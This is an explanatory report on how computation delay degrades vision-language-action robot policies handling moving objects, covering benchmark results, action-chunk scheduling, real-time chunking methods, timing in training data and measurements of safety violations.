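*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how delay affects performance, using simulated LIBERO tasks that current VLAs complete about 97 per cent of the time, but with one object now moving around a small loop. The robot had to drop a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, set a bowl down on a moving plate, lift a bowl off a moving cabinet, or pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The researchers tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 at target speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 metres per second, with added delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and ran each combination 200 times.

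When the target barely moved, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, about a sixteenth of walking speed, a delay of only 100 milliseconds reduced success from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent for setting the bowl on the plate, and from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent for picking the bowl up.

Old images cause more trouble when the robot sets down the bowl, because the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. They matter less with the basket, because its opening is 12.2 centimetres wide, but pauses matter more. The policies learned from demonstrations in which only the robot moved, and they move the hand at nearly the same pace however fast the target moves. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, stopping to compute cut π0.5's average approach speed by 34 per cent, and the arm fell behind the basket.

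### Three ways to schedule the computation

Suppose each movement takes 50 milliseconds, the model needs 100 milliseconds to compute an action chunk, and the robot uses five movements from each chunk. The robot can make the five movements and then hold still for 100 milliseconds, the length of two movements, while the model computes the next chunk.

The robot can also start computing when two of the five movements remain, so that the new chunk arrives just as they finish. The first two movements in that chunk are out of date by then, so the robot skips them. Or it can compute continuously, starting each computation as soon as the last one finishes and switching to each new chunk when it arrives.

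Let L be the delay in steps and H the number of movements the robot uses from each chunk. If the robot waits, or computes the next chunk while moving, it makes the first of these movements L steps after the image and the last one L + H − 1 steps after it. On average,

staleness = L + (H − 1)/2 steps.

With continuous recomputation, the robot uses only L movements from each chunk, so H equals L and

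staleness = (3L − 1)/2 steps.

In the example, L is 2 and H is 5. The last column shows how far a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second travels in that time.

| Schedule | Computations per second | Average staleness | Plate movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each chunk | 2.9 | 200 ms | 2 cm |
| Compute the next chunk while moving | 4 | 200 ms | 2 cm |
| Recompute continuously | 10 | 125 ms | 1.25 cm |

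On a real robot, the camera's own delay adds to these figures.

A robot acts on equally old observations whether it pauses to compute or computes while moving, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the pauses. With the basket moving at 0.1 metres per second and a delay of 200 milliseconds, removing the pauses raised the success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent for π0.5 and from 57 to 92 per cent for MolmoAct2, but only from 30 to 32 per cent for GR00T.

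Continuous recomputation helps most with precise tasks and short delays. With a 50-millisecond delay, its average staleness is one step, compared with two for a robot that has no delay but uses five movements per chunk. Success at setting the bowl on a plate moving at 0.125 metres per second rose from 51.5 to 70 per cent.

Computing while moving can also reduce success. With a delay of 250 milliseconds and a basket that hardly moved, the success rate of a robot that computed while moving fell from 93 to 76 per cent, while a robot that waited still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. The robot that kept moving was using the later half of each chunk, which the model had predicted furthest ahead.

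Wen and colleagues found that a delay affects success in much the same way as a faster target. Success at speed v with a delay is roughly equal to success at speed λv without one, where

λ = 1 + a × (s − s₀)/s₀ + b × I/H.

Here s is the staleness with the delay, s₀ is the staleness without it, and I is the number of steps the robot pauses per chunk. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each policy and task. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. If the robot waits for each chunk in the example above, λ is 1 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.4, or about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is then as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 metres per second with no delay. With continuous recomputation, the equivalent speed is 0.108 metres per second. For delays not used in the fitting, the formula was typically off by 5.7 percentage points for π0.5.

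The most accurate model in a nearly still scene wasn't always the best in a moving one. With no delay and a plate that barely moved, π0.5 succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time, MolmoAct2 74 per cent and GR00T 56 per cent. GR00T did best on the same task at higher speeds, with a 200-millisecond delay and pauses between chunks.

The group also tested MolmoAct2 on a small real arm. With still targets, it succeeded in every run, even at a delay of 467 milliseconds. In another task, at a delay of 267 milliseconds, it had to drop a small bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second. It succeeded in two of five runs when it waited for each chunk, four when it computed while moving, and all five when it recomputed continuously. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the order is consistent with the simulation results.

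### Why still scenes hide the problem

Many simulators pause while the model computes, so a model that takes a second gets the same score as one that takes a hundredth of a second. Letting the simulator keep running would change little if nothing but the robot moves. A mug on a counter will still be there a second later, so a slow robot will usually still finish its task, but later.

Wen and colleagues point out that one recent benchmark, MoveBench, leaves out the model's delay even though its objects move. A developer who compares models on such tests sees the benefit of a larger model but not the effect of its slower response.

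### Making a slow model act in time

A robot that computes its next chunk of actions while moving has to switch to it from the old chunk, and the two may conflict. The old chunk might take a mug to the left of a toaster and the new one to the right. When Wu and colleagues had a robot switch chunks without smoothing, the commanded angle of one joint jumped by about 46 degrees. Averaging the two chunks doesn't reliably help, because the average of a left path and a right path can run into the toaster.

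Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) developed a better solution for VLAs, called real-time chunking, in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. This method treats the movements the robot will make during the computation as fixed, and the model fills in the rest to fit them, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The researchers tested it on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle and folding shirts. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's work with real-time chunking, but averaging chunks at that delay made the arms shake so much that the robot's protective stop cut in.

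The method raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. More importantly for safety, the robot can't use new images to change movements it has already fixed. At the longest delay tested, those movements lasted about 320 milliseconds, long enough for a reaching hand to travel 64 centimetres. The shirts and candles in the tests didn't move by themselves, so the robot's working smoothly at that delay is weak evidence that it would react in time to a child.

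*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved this step into training. For each recorded chunk, the training program picks a random delay, gives the policy that many movements as fixed, and scores only its prediction of the rest. The robot needs no extra computation when it runs, and the total delay fell from 135 milliseconds to 108. In a simulator with moving objects, this version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more, but very slightly worse at zero or one. On a real robot, the two did about equally well at building boxes and making espresso.

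The benefit seems to depend on the robot and task. Wu and colleagues compared six methods on folding T-shirts, with 30 trials each. Real-time chunking did no better than switching chunks without smoothing, which succeeded 19 times. The original version of real-time chunking succeeded 18 times and the trained version 19. Legato, which trains the model to continue smoothly from the previous chunk, succeeded 29 times. VLASH, which predicts where the arm will be when the new chunk takes over, succeeded 28 times.

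A developer can also shorten the computation by using fewer refining steps per chunk. When Wu and colleagues cut the steps from five to two with Legato, successes fell from 29 to 26 out of 30. With a smoothing method, cutting them from ten to two lowered successes from 23 to 21. Either drop could be due to chance, but the movements also became about 20 per cent less smooth in both cases. The larger cut saved 40 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to walk 6 centimetres.

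*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) keeps the slow VLA and trains a small, fast policy to correct it. The VLA proposes several action chunks based on an older image. Just before the robot moves, the small policy adjusts each proposal using the latest image, and another program picks the one most likely to succeed. The tasks were picking a block off a turntable, balancing a ball on a plate, taking an object from another moving arm, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. The VLA's delay was 67 milliseconds for the turntable and 167 for the other tasks. After at most ten minutes of practice per task, average success rose from 42 to 97 per cent. Reinforcement learning with real-time chunking but without the last-moment corrections reached 83 per cent.

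This approach is somewhat less general, because each task needs its own practice and its own program to detect success. The reward also depended only on success, so a robot that snatched the object from the other arm received the same reward as one that took it gently. Practising with a person would expose that person to the robot's early mistakes.

Other designs pair a slow planner with a fast controller. According to *UniFS* (2026), the planner typically updates one to five times a second and the controller 20 to 50 times. *Leap-VLA* (2026) used this kind of design to cut the wait for each set of movements from 73.9 to 26.7 milliseconds. Its fast part uses fresh images but relies on an older interpretation of the scene, which somewhat lowers its success rate. *UniFS* notes that the planner's interpretation goes out of date if it runs much more slowly than the controller, but running it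 nearly as often loses most of the time saved.

The controller of the arm carrying tea might track a hand accurately while still relying on the planner's earlier classification of it as an adult's. If the planner updates once a second, it could take more than a second to recognise that a toddler has taken the adult's place. Two-speed designs therefore probably help more with physical hazards than with semantic ones.

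### What this asks of training data

Training a model to handle delay requires recordings with accurate timing. *FELT* (2026), a system for robots that use touch, corrected its camera timestamps because the images arrived 0.315 seconds late. Without that correction, a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second would appear about 3 centimetres behind its true position, which is the largest error the bowl task allows. *FELT* also discarded episodes in which camera and touch readings couldn't be matched to within 100 milliseconds. *FOMI* (2026) describes a stricter rule for dropped frames, which excludes an episode if consecutive images are more than 20 milliseconds apart.

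Correcting the timestamps still doesn't prepare a policy for delay. If every movement in the data follows from an up-to-date image, the policy learns to act as if its images are always current. The robot system in *Pixel* (2026) therefore records both when the sensor took each reading and when the computer received it. Developers can reproduce the delay between the two in training, or simulate a longer one by pairing each recorded movement with an older image, without recording anything new. *Chronos Policy* (2026) gives the policy the time each image was taken and the time each movement will happen, which helped its robots handle mismatched timing better.

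The simulated delays should resemble those the robot will face in use, including the worst ones. Black and colleagues trained for delays of up to 200 milliseconds in their real-robot tests. If a network connection occasionally adds half a second, a policy trained this way has to handle an unfamiliar delay while relying on its most outdated image.

Editing timestamps can't add movement to a recording. If only the robot moves, an old image shows the target in the same place as a new one, so training doesn't teach the policy to aim ahead. Datasets for household robots therefore need objects and people that move at realistic speeds, stop suddenly and change direction. The person who disturbs the task in β-Data could keep some objects moving while the operator reaches for them. In their real-arm tests, Wen and colleagues pulled objects along with a motor and a transparent wire. A team could move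 a doll's hand the same way, at a known speed.

The pace of the demonstrations also matters. People and robots do the same task at different speeds, and *DexRoam* (2026) reports that the success rate fell from 68.3 to 44.2 per cent when training no longer aligned their speeds.

Delay can still harm the performance of a model trained on recordings of moving objects. Wen and colleagues tested one such model, DynamicVLA, in a second simulator. With no delay, it could drop a can into a moving box at least half the time at box speeds up to 0.21 metres per second. With a delay of 240 milliseconds and pauses between chunks, it matched that success rate only up to 0.13 metres per second.

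### From success to harm

Nearly all of these results measure task completion, not harm, so success rates can favour the less safe schedule. A robot that stops to compute loses time, but it is less likely to hit someone during the pause than one that keeps moving based on old information.

A few experiments measure harm more directly. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested safety methods for robot arms steered by a person. When information about obstacles arrived 150 milliseconds late, the collision rate rose by 4.3 percentage points with a filter based on control barrier functions, and by 2.6 points with a method that predicts how obstacles will move. The tests did not involve a VLA.

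*When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) counted safety violations by π0.5 in 4,000 simulated runs. A run counted as a violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with a force of more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms. The researchers varied the delay and rotated the main camera away from its position in the training data.

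| Camera position | Violations with no delay | Violations with 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 points with the familiar view and 37 with the unfamiliar one. Liu and Thapa Magar suggest that each problem uses up part of a safety margin and that harm follows once the margin is gone. With the rotated camera, the delay also made failures more dangerous, raising the share of failed runs with a violation from 44 to 62 per cent. Gaps in training data and slow computation can therefore worsen each other's effects, and testing them separately would miss most of this risk.

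The table also allows a rough comparison of accuracy and speed. Suppose a larger model handled the rotated view as well as the familiar one but took 400 milliseconds longer. It would commit violations in about 8 per cent of runs, compared with 21.5 per cent for the smaller model with no delay. Accuracy would matter more than speed in these scenes, but they contained no people and nothing moved unless the robot moved it. Near a toddler, the slower model could easily be more dangerous.

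To test whether faster or more accurate models act more safely, a team would have to measure harm while varying model size, delay and arm speed. It could train three sizes of one model on the same recordings and have each control an arm carrying a mug of cold water past a doll's padded, moving hand, recording the contact force, the amount spilled and whether the mug reached the table in each run. The team would compare the models at equal delays to isolate the effect of size, then at their natural delays to see which one a manufacturer should use.

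Three model sizes, four delays and three arm speeds make 36 combinations. If the team ran each combination 300 times and no harm occurred, that would be enough to show a harm rate below about 1 per cent for each. This would take 10,800 runs, or 60 hours of robot time at 20 seconds a run. The team should repeat the runs in a kitchen unlike those in the training data, because delay is likely to cause the most harm there. It should also let the robot pause between chunks in some runs and keep moving in others.
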